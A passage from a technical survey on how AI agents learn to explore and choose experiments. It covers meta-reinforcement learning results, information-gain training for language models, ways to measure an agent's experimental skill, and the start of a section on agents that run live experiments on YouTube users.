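On the step before that, information can be worth something. If only the belief matters, V₁(b) is the largest of several straight-line functions of b, one for each action the agent might take. The largest of several straight lines is a convex function, so its average over the possible new beliefs is at least its value at the current belief. A free result therefore never lowers expected reward, and raises it only if some result would make the agent act differently. This is the same value of information as before, except that "the decision" now covers everything the agent will do later.

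Suppose a shop breaks on two consecutive days because of the same fault, which is equally likely to be any of four. Each day the agent can either try one of four fixes, which earns 1 point if it works, or run a diagnostic, which earns nothing but identifies the fault. Running the diagnostic today earns 0 points today and 1 tomorrow. Guessing earns, on average, 0.25 today and 0.5 tomorrow, because the agent either repeats a fix that worked or picks from the remaining three. If the trainer counts tomorrow's points at γ times today's, the diagnostic is better when γ > 0.25 + 0.5γ, which means γ > 0.5. With γ at 0.4, ideal training would produce an agent that guesses. If a new fault occurred each day, or if the agent forgot everything overnight, guessing would always be better.

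Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested all three conditions by removing them one at a time. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to choose among three options with unknown success rates. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is choice with perfect knowledge, the model scored 0.70 when the same options lasted for 30 episodes on average. When the options changed every episode, it scored 0.04, within the margin of error of zero. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads) to 32 also lowered its score to about zero.

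The discount had a less predictable effect. With no weight on later episodes, the agent still explored the three options about as well as before, but its score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 on a small grid where it had to find its way to a goal. Rentschler and Roberts think the agent had come to imitate Thompson sampling, a method that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. The agent's choices were erratic at first and settled down as evidence came in. If they are right, the agent varied its choices without valuing what it would learn, which is closer to random exploration than to an experiment, and a trainer who looked only at the score for the three options would not have noticed.

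### Five variables, four interventions and a quiz

Dasgupta and colleagues were the first to show directly that this kind of training can produce causal reasoning. Each of their puzzles had five linked variables, one of them hidden. Each possible link had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which allows 59,049 puzzles. Each variable equalled the weighted sum of its causes plus a little noise. The hidden variable had no causes of its own, so it could act as a confounder for the other four.

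Each trial had four information steps and one quiz step. At an information step, the agent picked a visible variable, the program set it to 5, and the agent saw what happened to the others. At the quiz step, the program set a random visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then picked the variable it expected to have the highest value, and its reward was that variable's actual value. Because the quiz used −5 instead of 5, the agent couldn't simply repeat a result it had memorised. An agent that used a quiz action too early, or an information action too late, lost 10 points. The agent got no reward for choosing informative variables, so it could learn to choose them only through the effect on its quiz reward.

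Dasgupta and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the agent on 408 puzzles it had never seen. These were 12 random puzzles and every version of them with the variables relabelled, so no test puzzle was a relabelled training puzzle. Random answers score −1.25 on average, and an agent that has only learned to avoid the variable set to −5 scores 0.

Agents that could intervene did only marginally better overall than agents that could instead pick a variable and see a case where it happened to equal 5 (p = 0.06). But their advantage was clear where the hidden variable confounded the quiz (p = 0.00001). The second result is more convincing because those are the cases where an intervention should help. In other cases, an agent can often work out the answer from observation.

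Dasgupta and colleagues also compared agents that chose their own interventions with agents that received random ones, and the first group earned significantly more. They conclude that the agents made tailored choices, but the comparison can't establish this, because an agent that set each variable once in a fixed order would also beat the random group. Four independent random picks from four variables include all four only 9% of the time, and include 2.7 different variables on average. Setting each variable once is generally enough to solve the puzzle when there is no noise. The training clearly taught the agents not to waste steps, but the comparison doesn't show whether they also adapted each choice to the previous result.

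The ranking of agents stayed the same with six variables, which allow about 14 million puzzles, and with nonlinear links between variables. These worlds are still very small, and Dasgupta and colleagues describe the domain as deliberately simple. The agents knew what all the visible variables were and what kind of question was coming. Each action set one variable, and its effect ended immediately. In a live shop, a restart changes many things together, some of them permanently, and the agent isn't given a list of variables. Interventions also carried no penalty in these puzzles, so the agents had no reason to learn when to leave a system alone.

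### Searching and guessing

Thompson sampling is a popular shortcut for exploration, but it falls well short of the Bayes-adaptive standard. In its usual form for these tasks, the agent draws one possible task from its belief and acts for a while as if that task were the real one. Humplik and colleagues compared their own agent with PEARL, an earlier agent that explores this way. Both had to find a hidden target on a semicircle.

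PEARL went to one spot per episode and picked another for the next episode if the target wasn't there. The agent that Humplik and colleagues trained swept along as much of the semicircle as it could in each episode, skipping the parts it had already searched, and found the target much sooner. With ten possible spots, going to one new spot per episode takes 5.5 episodes on average, while a single sweep past all ten takes one. An agent that always acts as if it knows where the target is will never sweep, because sweeping is only useful when the location is unknown.

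Humplik and colleagues got this behaviour partly by using the trainer's knowledge of which task the program drew, which trainers usually have but don't use. They trained a separate belief network to predict the task from the agent's experience. The rest of the agent receives this network's estimate but never the correct answer. On four simulated robot tasks, agents whose belief network learned from task descriptions did better than all agents without such help.

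An overseer can also read the agent's beliefs from its belief network. In one task, a rolling robot had to discover a hidden sequence of neighbouring tiles on a three-by-three grid. Once it had found the first two tiles, its belief about the third narrowed to the tiles that neighbour those two, as it should. The network's final probabilities are a close but inexact guide to what drives the agent, because the part that chooses actions takes its input from an inner layer of the network instead.

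### Why exploring and exploiting are hard to learn together

Rewarding an agent only for the final task can in principle teach it both to explore and to use what it finds, but not having learned one skill can keep it from learning the other. For example, a robot chef gains nothing from finding the ingredients until it can cook, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*.

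In their simplest example, one of several actions reveals the task. Early in training, the agent takes this action but hasn't yet learned to use the result, so it gets little reward. The algorithm therefore assigns the action a low value, and the agent mostly stops taking it. If there are eight actions and the agent picks at random a tenth of the time, it will see the revealing result only about once in 80 episodes, which gives it very little practice at using it. The agent can eventually recover, but needs far more training.

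Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, trains the two skills separately. It again relies on the trainer knowing the task during training. One network turns the task's label μ into a short code z, and a second learns to do the job with z as a guide. Together they maximise

expected reward − λ · I(z; μ),

where I(z; μ) is the amount of information that z carries about the label and λ sets the price of that information. The price makes the code drop whatever the job doesn't need, such as the colour of the kitchen walls. The agent can learn to cook in this way before it can search.

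A third network learns to explore, without seeing the label. Its reward at each step is

log q(z | history with the new result) − log q(z | history before it) − c,

where q is a network that guesses z from the history and c is a small charge per step. Over an episode the middle terms cancel, and what remains is how much better q can guess z at the end than at the start, less the charges. This is information gain, but only about facts that have already turned out to matter for the job. On a new task, where there is no label, q supplies the code from whatever the exploration found. Liu and colleagues prove that if the networks are flexible enough and one episode is long enough to uncover everything relevant, this split training still leads to the highest possible reward.

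The researchers tested DREAM on grid worlds where coloured buses lead to unknown places. It learned to ride the useful buses and ignore the useless grey ones. Without the penalty on information, it explored the grey buses too. In another version, a map showed where every bus went, and DREAM learned to visit it. Thompson sampling can't learn this even with unlimited training, because it acts as if it already knew the destinations, which would make the map useless. In a three-dimensional world where a sign gave the colour of the correct object, only DREAM learned to read the sign. The rival methods that learned to explore and to do the task together stayed away from all the objects to avoid being penalised.

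Liu and colleagues designed these tests to be hard for the rivals, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. Still, the results matter for reading training logs. An agent that never experiments may be stuck at an early stage of learning, so the absence of experiments in a log doesn't mean they would have been useless.

### Learning from other people's experiments

An agent can also learn to experiment without running any experiments in training. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained only to copy the recorded actions of an expert program. The expert worked on puzzles much like those of Dasgupta and colleagues. It set each of five variables in turn, worked out how they were linked, and then chose the best action for raising a particular variable.

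The recordings left out every puzzle in which variable D influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test, the agent had to raise E, and D was the main influence on E. The agent earned close to the highest possible reward, although it was acting for itself for the first time. Its choices matched the best strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far.

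Setting every variable in turn is easy to copy, so the agent had mainly learned to interpret results it had never seen. A second test made choosing experiments harder. It used ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to test each of those five once and leave the others alone, even when that combination of five had never appeared in the recordings. The cue made this easier, since the agent didn't have to discover which variables were relevant.

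Lampinen and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. Four worked examples in its prompt covered two of these features, and the test used the third. The model could do this only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that learn by acting to be more reliable than agents that only copy. The recordings they used did contain an expert's experiments, but the text that language models learn from also contains experiments, in scientific papers and in accounts of people debugging software. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent won't experiment just because nobody trained it to.

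### Where the results stand in 2026

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later applied meta-reinforcement learning to language-model agents in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They trained a model of 4 billion parameters with a method called LaMer. The agent gets three attempts at each task and writes a note to itself after each failure. Reward from later attempts counts towards earlier ones, discounted by the γ from the two-day example, which is usually set to 0.6. The table compares LaMer's success rates with those of the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried.

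| Task | Training | First attempt | Within three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | Ordinary | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | LaMer | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Ordinary | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the LaMer agent does worse at first and much better later, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some early reward to learn. In Sokoban the whole board is visible from the start, so the gain there probably comes from learning from mistakes rather than uncovering hidden information. LaMer also did better on two kinds of household task that it had not trained on, with 81.0% against 58.1% on one and 50.2% against 36.0% on the other. Training took about twice as long because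 each attempt has to wait for the one before.

Jiang and colleagues also report that LaMer agents behave in more varied ways than ordinarily trained ones, and take this as a sign of exploration. This is weak evidence, because the untrained model behaved in the most varied ways of all and solved the fewest tasks. Agents did best on MineSweeper with a discount of about 0.9 and on the other two tasks with about 0.6, so a trainer can't expect one value to suit every task.

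The main obstacle is still a shortage of varied training tasks. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field uses toy problems because varied environments and reward functions are hard to make. Environments are getting easier to make, partly because language models can write the code for them, but it is still hard to anticipate every goal that someone might give an agent. The researchers tested agents on a grid whose layout and rewards they could vary separately. The agents coped with new tasks only after training on many layouts and many reward functions.

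Grigsby and colleagues propose combining meta-reinforcement learning with a method in which agents practise without a set goal and later infer the goal from the rewards they see. Agents trained only in the second way can handle new goals in a familiar environment, but they fail when the environment changes too. The combined method, MetaBFM, matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of task and also handled reward functions outside its training set. It was tested on a toy grid and a simulated humanoid robot, so someone training an agent for something like a live web service would have to test whether these skills carry over.

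### What a trainer can check

To test whether an agent's choice of experiments helps, a trainer can train and test a copy whose experiments are chosen at random. If the copy does just as well, the agent's choices add nothing. The copy needs its own training because a network that has only seen the results of its own choices may misread random ones. The trainer should also add a control that runs a fixed list of experiments in order, since the agent may beat random choice only because it doesn't repeat experiments. To see whether the agent adapts, the trainer can change only the result of its first experiment and check whether its second experiment changes.

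Held-out tasks test whether the skill extends beyond the training set, but how much they reveal depends largely on what the trainer holds out. New examples of familiar faults are an easy test. Holding out a whole kind of relationship, as Lampinen and colleagues did with D and E, is a harder and more informative test. Humplik and colleagues found that 100 training tasks were typically enough in their simpler environments, but about 600 were not quite enough for the hidden tile sequences. More variety usually helps, though it may also favour agents that seek reward for its own sake, which a later section discusses.

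Beck and colleagues explain that agents which learn their entire learning method from data, like most of those above, adapt quickly to familiar kinds of task but often struggle with unfamiliar ones. Agents that use a standard learning algorithm, and learn only a good starting point for it, can eventually learn quite new tasks. However, they need more attempts, and in a kitchen such an agent might touch a hot stove several times before it learned not to. For work on live systems, that may be reason enough to prefer the agents that adapt quickly and restrict them to the tasks they trained for.

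The last check is whether the agent stops experimenting once it knows the answer. The puzzles of Dasgupta and colleagues can't show this, because the number of steps was fixed. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, train agents that decide when to stop. The agent loses 1 point for each query and, when it stops, earns λ times the probability of the most likely answer. If λ is 20 and there is time for only one more query, the agent should run it only if it expects it to raise this probability by more than 5 percentage points. An agent that is already certain has nothing to gain from another query and should stop. Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, extend the method to answers on a continuous scale, such as the best value for a setting.

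A trainer can test whether any agent runs unnecessary experiments by putting the answer in the first log it reads and counting the experiments that follow. The agent might reasonably run one to confirm the answer. If it runs many more, either it missed the answer or it has learned in training to experiment whether or not it needs to. The trainer can ask it for the answer to help tell which.

An agent that stops at the right time on average may still stop too early on rare faults. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano limit the error rate across all training tasks together, so an agent with a 5% limit could misdiagnose every case of a fault that makes up 5% of those tasks. The trainer should therefore measure errors separately for each fault. The reward that Russo, Welch and Pacchiano use also penalizes every query equally, as DREAM's does every step. Under such a reward, restarting a live checkout brings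 the same penalty as reading a log, and an agent will learn to prefer the log only if the trainer sets a larger penalty for the restart.

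## Training language models to gather information, and measuring the result

The agents in the previous section mostly chose from a short list of actions. A language model can propose an experiment that nobody listed in advance, and it can already predict a good deal about the result. But it has no explicit table of hypotheses and probabilities from which to calculate expected information gain (EIG). A developer can extract such a table from the model at every step, extract it only during training to compute rewards, or write a separate model of the experiment and train the language model on that.

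Most researchers who study how language models gather information use Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a hidden target by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Each question is a small experiment that uses up a turn but has no side effects, so the game tests whether a model can choose an informative experiment, but not whether it would avoid a harmful one.

### Calculating information gain at every turn

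*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and does the calculation during the game. At each turn, a program asks the model to list possible targets. The model checks each candidate against all the earlier answers, and the program drops those that don't fit and gives the rest equal probabilities. The model then proposes questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for each candidate. The program uses these probabilities to compute each question's EIG and asks the question with the highest EIG.

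In an illustration by Choudhury and colleagues, the target is a famous man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, of which only 0.17 would remain for someone who knew the target, so the EIG is 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has a similar uncertainty, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of that would remain even for someone who knew who he was, so the EIG is only 0.01 bits. A method that only looked for unpredictable answers would rate the two questions about equally.

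GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals with the method, compared with 45 when the researchers simply prompted it for an informative question. Across six models and three kinds of target, the average gain was 37.4 percentage points. All six models are old now, but the trials that removed one part of the method are still instructive. When the program kept candidates that contradicted earlier answers, GPT-4o's success on animals fell from 93% to 25%. When the program kept the filter but let GPT-4o judge which question was most informative, success was 70%, so the model was much better at supplying the inputs to the calculation than at combining them.

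This approach needs no training, works with any model, and produces a list of the hypotheses still under consideration, which an overseer can read. But it is slow, and it depends on the model's own estimates. Two later groups that tested it against their own methods found smaller and less reliable gains, and in some of their trials it did worse than the plain model. Their models were small, but that can't fully explain the results, because Choudhury and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 8% to 63% on animals. Operators should test the method on the model they plan to use.

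### Moving the calculation into training

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same calculation as a training reward. The model gets a higher reward for questions with a high EIG under its own beliefs. It also gets 5 points for naming the target and loses 1 for each question that doesn't name it. At first the model hardly ever named anything, so for the first half of training the researchers rewarded only the outcome.

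After training, the model asks its question directly, which made a game 25 to 36 times faster than with BED-LLM. The success rate more than doubled for a model with 7 billion parameters, but for one with 14 billion it rose by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to write a list of hypotheses. But because the model supplies the probabilities for its own reward, its blind spots also affect the reward, and the scoring shifts whenever training changes the weights.

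Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, avoid this by fixing the hypotheses and the outcome probabilities outside the model. They wrote a list of 200 animals, gave each the same starting probability, and had a larger model, GPT-5, estimate how likely "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for any question about any animal. If h is the game so far, the reward for asking question x is

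r(x) = Σ over θ of p(θ | h) · Σ over y of p(y | θ, x) · [log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | h, x)],

where θ runs over the 200 animals and y over the three answers. This is EIG in its predictive form.

The reward averages over every possible answer instead of using the actual one, which removes much of the luck. Suppose all 200 animals are still possible and the model asks whether the target is an okapi. If it is, the model gains 7.6 bits, but that happens only once in 200 games, so the average gain is about 0.05 bits. A reward based on the actual answer would occasionally be very high for this poor question. In a direct comparison, the averaged reward led to a solve rate of 43.3% on animals, against 34.0% for the reward based on actual answers. It also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities (17.3% against 23.3%).

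The trained model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, writes out some reasoning before each question, and training reinforces the reasoning and the question together. Training the reasoning mattered for unfamiliar categories. The model practised only on animals, but it also had a higher solve rate than the untrained model on plants, celebrities and countries. A version that Kriz and colleagues trained to ask questions without reasoning did worse than the untrained model on plants. Telling the untrained model to reason first, without any training, lowered its solve rate in every category. The animals in the test were not training targets, but they were among the 200 on the list used to calculate the reward, so the results on the other categories are better evidence of a general skill.

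A game took 38.9 seconds, about 61 times faster than the 2,376 seconds BED-LLM took. Training took 250 steps of about 47 seconds each, so the time saved equals the training time after about five games, not counting the time needed to prepare the practice games. An overseer can also read and correct the fixed list before training starts, though someone has to decide what goes on it.

### When the list is too narrow

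To test the effect of a bad list, Kriz and colleagues trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals. They told both models that the target would be an animal. If half the animals on a list are mammals, "Is it a mammal?" provides one bit of information. On a list of mammals, the answer is always yes, so the question provides no information and training discourages it.

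The mammals-only model did worse than the broadly trained model on mammals and much worse on other animals, where it also did worse than a model with no training. On animals in general, its solve rate was 16.7%, compared with 41.3% for the broadly trained model. The mammals-only model also saw only mammals as targets, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A longer list of animals also helped with unfamiliar categories. Going from 100 animals to 200 raised the solve rate on plants from 28.0% to 40.7%, but on animals only from 41.3% to 43.3%.

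Training an agent to repair online shops could go wrong in the same way. If every practice fault lies inside the checkout program, the agent will learn not to check whether a fault lies outside it. A calculation made during the repair can at least include new hypotheses as they come up, but a trained habit of skipping a test stays in the weights, and the operator may not notice it until a fault occurs outside the program.

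### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

Kriz and colleagues also tested their method on MediQ, a simulated clinic in which a model questions a patient before someone chooses a diagnosis. For this test they trained a separate model, rather than reusing the one that had practised on animals. In its training games, it had to guess a disease from a list of 50 in dermatology, neurology or gastroenterology. Each model tested on MediQ asked five questions, and GPT-5 both played the patient and made the diagnosis, so any difference in accuracy came from the questions.

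After training, accuracy rose from 90.5% (standard error 3.0) to 94.7% (2.3) on 95 dermatology cases whose diagnoses were not on the training list, and from 84.8% (3.8) to 90.2% (3.1) on 92 cases from specialties outside the training games. That is four more correct diagnoses in the first group and five in the second. If we treat the trained and untrained results as independent, each gain is only about 1.1 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Pooling the two groups raises this ratio to about 1.6. Both models saw the same patients, so a case-by-case comparison could give stronger evidence, depending on how many correct diagnoses the trained model lost as well as how many it gained. The average probability that GPT-5 gave the right answer also rose in both groups. The improvement is plausible but uncertain, and it comes from a single training run.

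Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, obtained much larger gains on the tasks they trained for. They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to copy the questions and written beliefs of a teacher, a small program that tracks probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG). On a puzzle about hidden logic circuits, the model went from solving no cases to 93%. In a word-guessing game, its average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4. They then trained models on two tasks at a time and tested them on a third, where they found no gains.

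| Study | Practice | Test | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hartmann and colleagues, 7B model | Twenty Questions | MediQ, correct answers | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| Hartmann and colleagues, 14B model | Twenty Questions | MediQ, correct answers | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Kriz and colleagues | Guessing diseases | MediQ, new dermatology diagnoses | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Kriz and colleagues | Guessing diseases | MediQ, other specialties | 84.8% | 90.2% |
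| Li and colleagues | Films and words | Hidden circuits solved | 0% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | Circuits and films | Word found in three attempts | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Circuits and words | Best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The results most likely differ because some tests were closer to the training than others. Plants and countries are new topics in the same game. The medical model was trained on diseases before it was tested on patients, and those diseases came from MediQ's own answer options. Li and colleagues tested transfer between much less similar tasks, since a circuit puzzle has a different kind of hidden fact, question and answer from a film recommendation. The results of Hartmann and colleagues fit this explanation, because they tested their models on MediQ directly after training on Twenty Questions, and accuracy barely changed.

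The training method may matter too. A model that copies a teacher can learn surface habits that happened to work. Li and colleagues trained a model to rank questions about films and words, then tested it on circuits. It favoured inputs with many ones, and its first choices were worse than the untrained model's. Kriz and colleagues rewarded a model for its own reasoning, which could encourage a more general method. Their version without reasoning was less consistent on new topics. Prior knowledge could also matter, since a language model's training data includes a lot about diseases and plants but nothing about the wiring of a particular hidden circuit.

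The difference in results isn't fully explained by the fact that Li and colleagues' models had to give the final answer themselves, while GPT-5 gave the diagnosis in the clinic. Li and colleagues also scored the questions separately from the answers, and training on the other two tasks never improved a task's questions more than very slightly. On circuits, it made the questions much worse. Running Kriz and colleagues' animal-trained model on the circuits would help to separate the remaining explanations. Until someone does, an operator should assume that training improves an agent's experiments on tasks like those it practised, and should test the agent on any task less similar.

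### Choosing scientific experiments

The results of real experiments are harder to predict than a "yes" or "no". *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from published biology. The model receives a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell, along with descriptions of 16 related experiments. The results are hidden, and the model chooses which to reveal, one at a time.

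The researchers trained two models for this. The first, Ibis0, estimates the probability that a hypothesis is true. Its reward falls with the square of its error, so it earns the most on average by giving the true probability. The second simulates results. To score an experiment, the program uses Ibis0 to estimate the chance of a supportive result. The simulator then writes one supportive and one unsupportive result, and Ibis0 estimates the hypothesis's probability after each. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. A supportive result has a 60% chance and would raise the hypothesis to 70%, while an unsupportive one would lower it to 20%. The average uncertainty left is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.722 = 0.818 bits, so the experiment's score is about 0.18 bits.

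The first experiment chosen in this way yielded 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with 0.062 for the best result from prompting a model to choose and 0.023 for a random choice. The claim that the trained models extract about 2.5 times as much information is based on the first two figures. The prompted models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since replaced. In one of the three fields, the effects of drugs on genes, the trained and prompted methods performed about equally well.

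The figure of 2.5 depends on the model used to measure information. Igoe and colleagues scored every method by how much its experiments changed the beliefs of one version of Ibis0, which may favour experiments that Ibis0 itself selected. They also tracked how much probability went to the correct conclusion as results came in. On that measure, the trained method needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than Claude Opus 5. The second measure is closer to what a scientist wants, and the trained method's advantage is much smaller on it.

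Accurate probabilities alone did not help Ibis0 choose experiments. When the researchers prompted it to pick one directly, it did no better than the other prompted models. Choudhury and colleagues had found something similar when they let GPT-4o pick from a list of good questions. In both cases, models chose better when a program did the calculation.

In the biology test, all experiments use the same resources, and revealing a published result takes no laboratory time. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses resource use more directly. Its agent does machine-learning research, where a full experiment can use a lot of computing. Before running one, the agent reviews the lessons it recorded from earlier experiments on the same topic. If these settle whether the idea is worth pursuing, it goes ahead, revises the idea or drops it.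 If they don't, it works out which observation is missing and runs a pilot of at most 120 seconds to get it.

On 25 research topics, the agent scored 0.674 out of 1, against 0.596 for the best rival, and used 11.4% fewer tokens. Its score fell to 0.565 without pilots and to 0.506 without the recorded lessons. A language model graded the work, and although Wei and colleagues set out to reduce the computing that experiments use, they report savings only in tokens. The approach still seems sensible for a repair agent if the operator limits both what a pilot may disturb and how long it may run.

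### Do models respond to results?

Even a well-chosen experiment is wasted if the agent ignores the result, and recent findings on whether agents use their results seem to conflict. *EvoSCM* (2026), which describes an agent that revises causal models, cites work by Ríos-García and colleagues in which evidence against a hypothesis rarely led an agent to change it. Kriz and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gupta, Hartford and Liu that language models are insensitive to experimental feedback and rely more on prior knowledge.

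Direct measurements of belief suggest the opposite, that models overreact to new evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares what reasoning models believe before and after each new piece of data. The first result changed their beliefs the most, overwriting most of what they had believed before, and later changes were closer to the right size. The models also did worse at the task than the best statistical method. Igoe and colleagues found overreaction in every model they tested. The worst was an untrained model answering without reasoning, whose beliefs changed about eight times as much as the evidence justified. Their trained model changed its beliefs by close to the right amount.

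These findings are compatible if a model can change its stated probability too much and its plans too little. An agent might lower its confidence from 80% to 50% after a failed test and then carry on with the same idea. The strength of the initial belief may also matter. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that has to record each hypothesis, test and change of belief. Its final verdicts mostly followed the evidence, but it never reversed its view of a hypothesis it was initially more than 70% sure of. The agent may have given too little weight to contrary evidence, or those hypotheses may have been right.

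Some failures have little to do with belief. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models became more likely to repeat a software call after seeing it fail. Before the failure, none of them would have written that exact call as its first choice, but afterwards they did so in 19% of cases. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the call's text from the transcript, and the error message made little difference. In a separate test on repairing code, error reports did steer the models away from the faulty program. For small models, it may help to replace a failed command in the transcript with a short description of what went wrong.

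An overseer can measure how an agent responds to a result by comparing its new belief with the one Bayes' rule gives. In the first shop example, a successful test order was nine times as likely if the payment provider was at fault as if it was not, so it should have raised the provider's probability from 20% to 69%. An agent that reports 95% has treated the evidence as 76 to 1, and one that reports 25% has treated it as 1.3 to 1. The overseer should then check whether the agent's next action fits its new belief, because an agent can report the right probability and still ignore it.

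### How to measure an agent's skill

The first measure is information per step, which requires a task whose true hypotheses and outcome probabilities the tester knows. The tester runs an exact calculation alongside the agent, based on the agent's experiments and results, without showing it to the agent. Li and colleagues use this to report how often the agent picks the best available question and how many bits it loses when it doesn't. Suppose a reliable test has ruled out the shop's settings file as the cause, and the agent runs the same test again. It learns nothing, while restarting the checkout in diagnostic mode would have yielded 0.65 bits on average, so the agent loses 0.65 bits on that step. The tester can judge the agent's score by comparing it with the scores of a random chooser and a greedy one.

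Measuring information gained per step can undervalue an agent that plans ahead. Kriz and colleagues trained two small models on a puzzle with 32 diseases, where one test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which other tests will work. One model's reward covered only the next result, and the other's covered the next two. After one test, the model rewarded over two results could identify 3.1% of diseases, compared with 5.2% for the other. After five tests, the figures were 75.0% and 30.2%. The tester should also report the total information gained by the end of each episode.

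The tester should next measure final success and work out whether failures come from the experiments or from how the agent interpreted the results. One way is to calculate the best answer exactly from the agent's own record and compare it with the agent's answer. Li and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to copy the teacher's questions but not its beliefs. The model recommended the best film 8.5% of the time. An exact calculation would have found it 30.5% of the time using the answers the model received, and 47.3% of the time using the answers to the teacher's questions. The model could have asked better questions, but it also failed to use most of the information it gathered. Training it to write down its beliefs as well as copy the questions raised its success to 34.5%.

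*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets out a similar comparison for scientific tasks. A language model chooses experiments and updates its beliefs on the results. A Bayesian calculation updates on the same results, and a Bayesian agent with the same starting beliefs chooses its own experiments. A large gap between the model and the calculation suggests that the model updates poorly, while a large gap between the calculation and the Bayesian agent suggests that the model chooses experiments poorly.

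The tester should report the time, money and tokens an agent uses, all of which are easy to count, alongside its success, because an agent that runs more experiments will usually find more answers. The studies above leave out disturbance to other people and systems, since their experiments cause hardly any. A tester who is approving an agent for live work has to add it, preferably as a separate figure so that savings in time, money or tokens can't hide it.

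Measuring whether an agent stops asking questions at the right time takes two error rates. Hartmann and colleagues count an agent as overconfident when it commits to a wrong answer, and as underconfident when it keeps asking although it could already answer correctly. Their training lowered the smaller model's overconfidence on MediQ from 36.1% to 33.4%, but raised its underconfidence from 10.6% to 11.7%. A tester who looked at only one rate could mistake a shift towards or away from caution for better judgement. The medical test of Kriz and colleagues doesn't measure stopping, because every model had to ask exactly five questions.

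To measure transfer, the tester can use held-out tasks that are less and less like the training tasks. At each stage, the tester should compare the agent with the untrained model and with a model trained for that task. The format also has to be fair. Li and colleagues first tested each trained model with the other tasks' usual instructions. The model trained to guess words gave a readable action on only 29% of its turns in the film task, so they switched to a common format before judging its skill.

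Small tests can't reliably detect small improvements. To detect an improvement from 88% to 93% four times out of five, a tester who runs each model on different cases needs about 535 cases per model. Using the same cases for both usually reduces that number. The tester should also repeat the training. Li and colleagues happened to train two models on identical word-guessing dialogues with the same settings. One model needed 19.2 attempts on average and the other 15.4, because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic during training.

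## Deciding whether an agent may experiment on people

Companies already let agents run experiments on their users, and these experiments can leave some users worse off.

### Agents that test on the public

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that redesign the model YouTube uses to rank videos. The first looks for promising changes. It runs every five minutes, rewrites parts of the model's code, trains the altered versions and scores them on logged data. Some changes affect how the model learns or how its network is built. Others affect the reward, the formula that defines a good recommendation. To find a better reward, the agent searches user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer.

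The second agent runs once a day and decides which changes real viewers will see. It ranks the candidates in a shared journal of past trials, assigns live traffic to the best ones and writes the results back into the journal. When a candidate drops out of the top group, the agent ends its experiment.

This second agent aims to raise what Wang and colleagues call north star metrics, the measures that the business ultimately cares about. Its published prompt also lists guardrails, which are limits on how much an experiment may worsen other metrics, such as "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%". These limits are instructions to a language model, and Wang and colleagues describe no separate program that enforces them. The agent reviews its experiments only once a day.

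They report live results for nine changes. The largest gain was 1.10%, on a metric for one part of YouTube, and most of the others were 0.2% or less. On a YouTube-wide metric, the agents' changes did better, on average, than 64% of the launches engineers had developed by hand over six months. Detecting such small effects requires many viewers. One change raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.06%, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points. If that metric's standard deviation across viewers equals its average, a margin this narrow requires about 85 million people in each group, though statistical adjustments can reduce the number.

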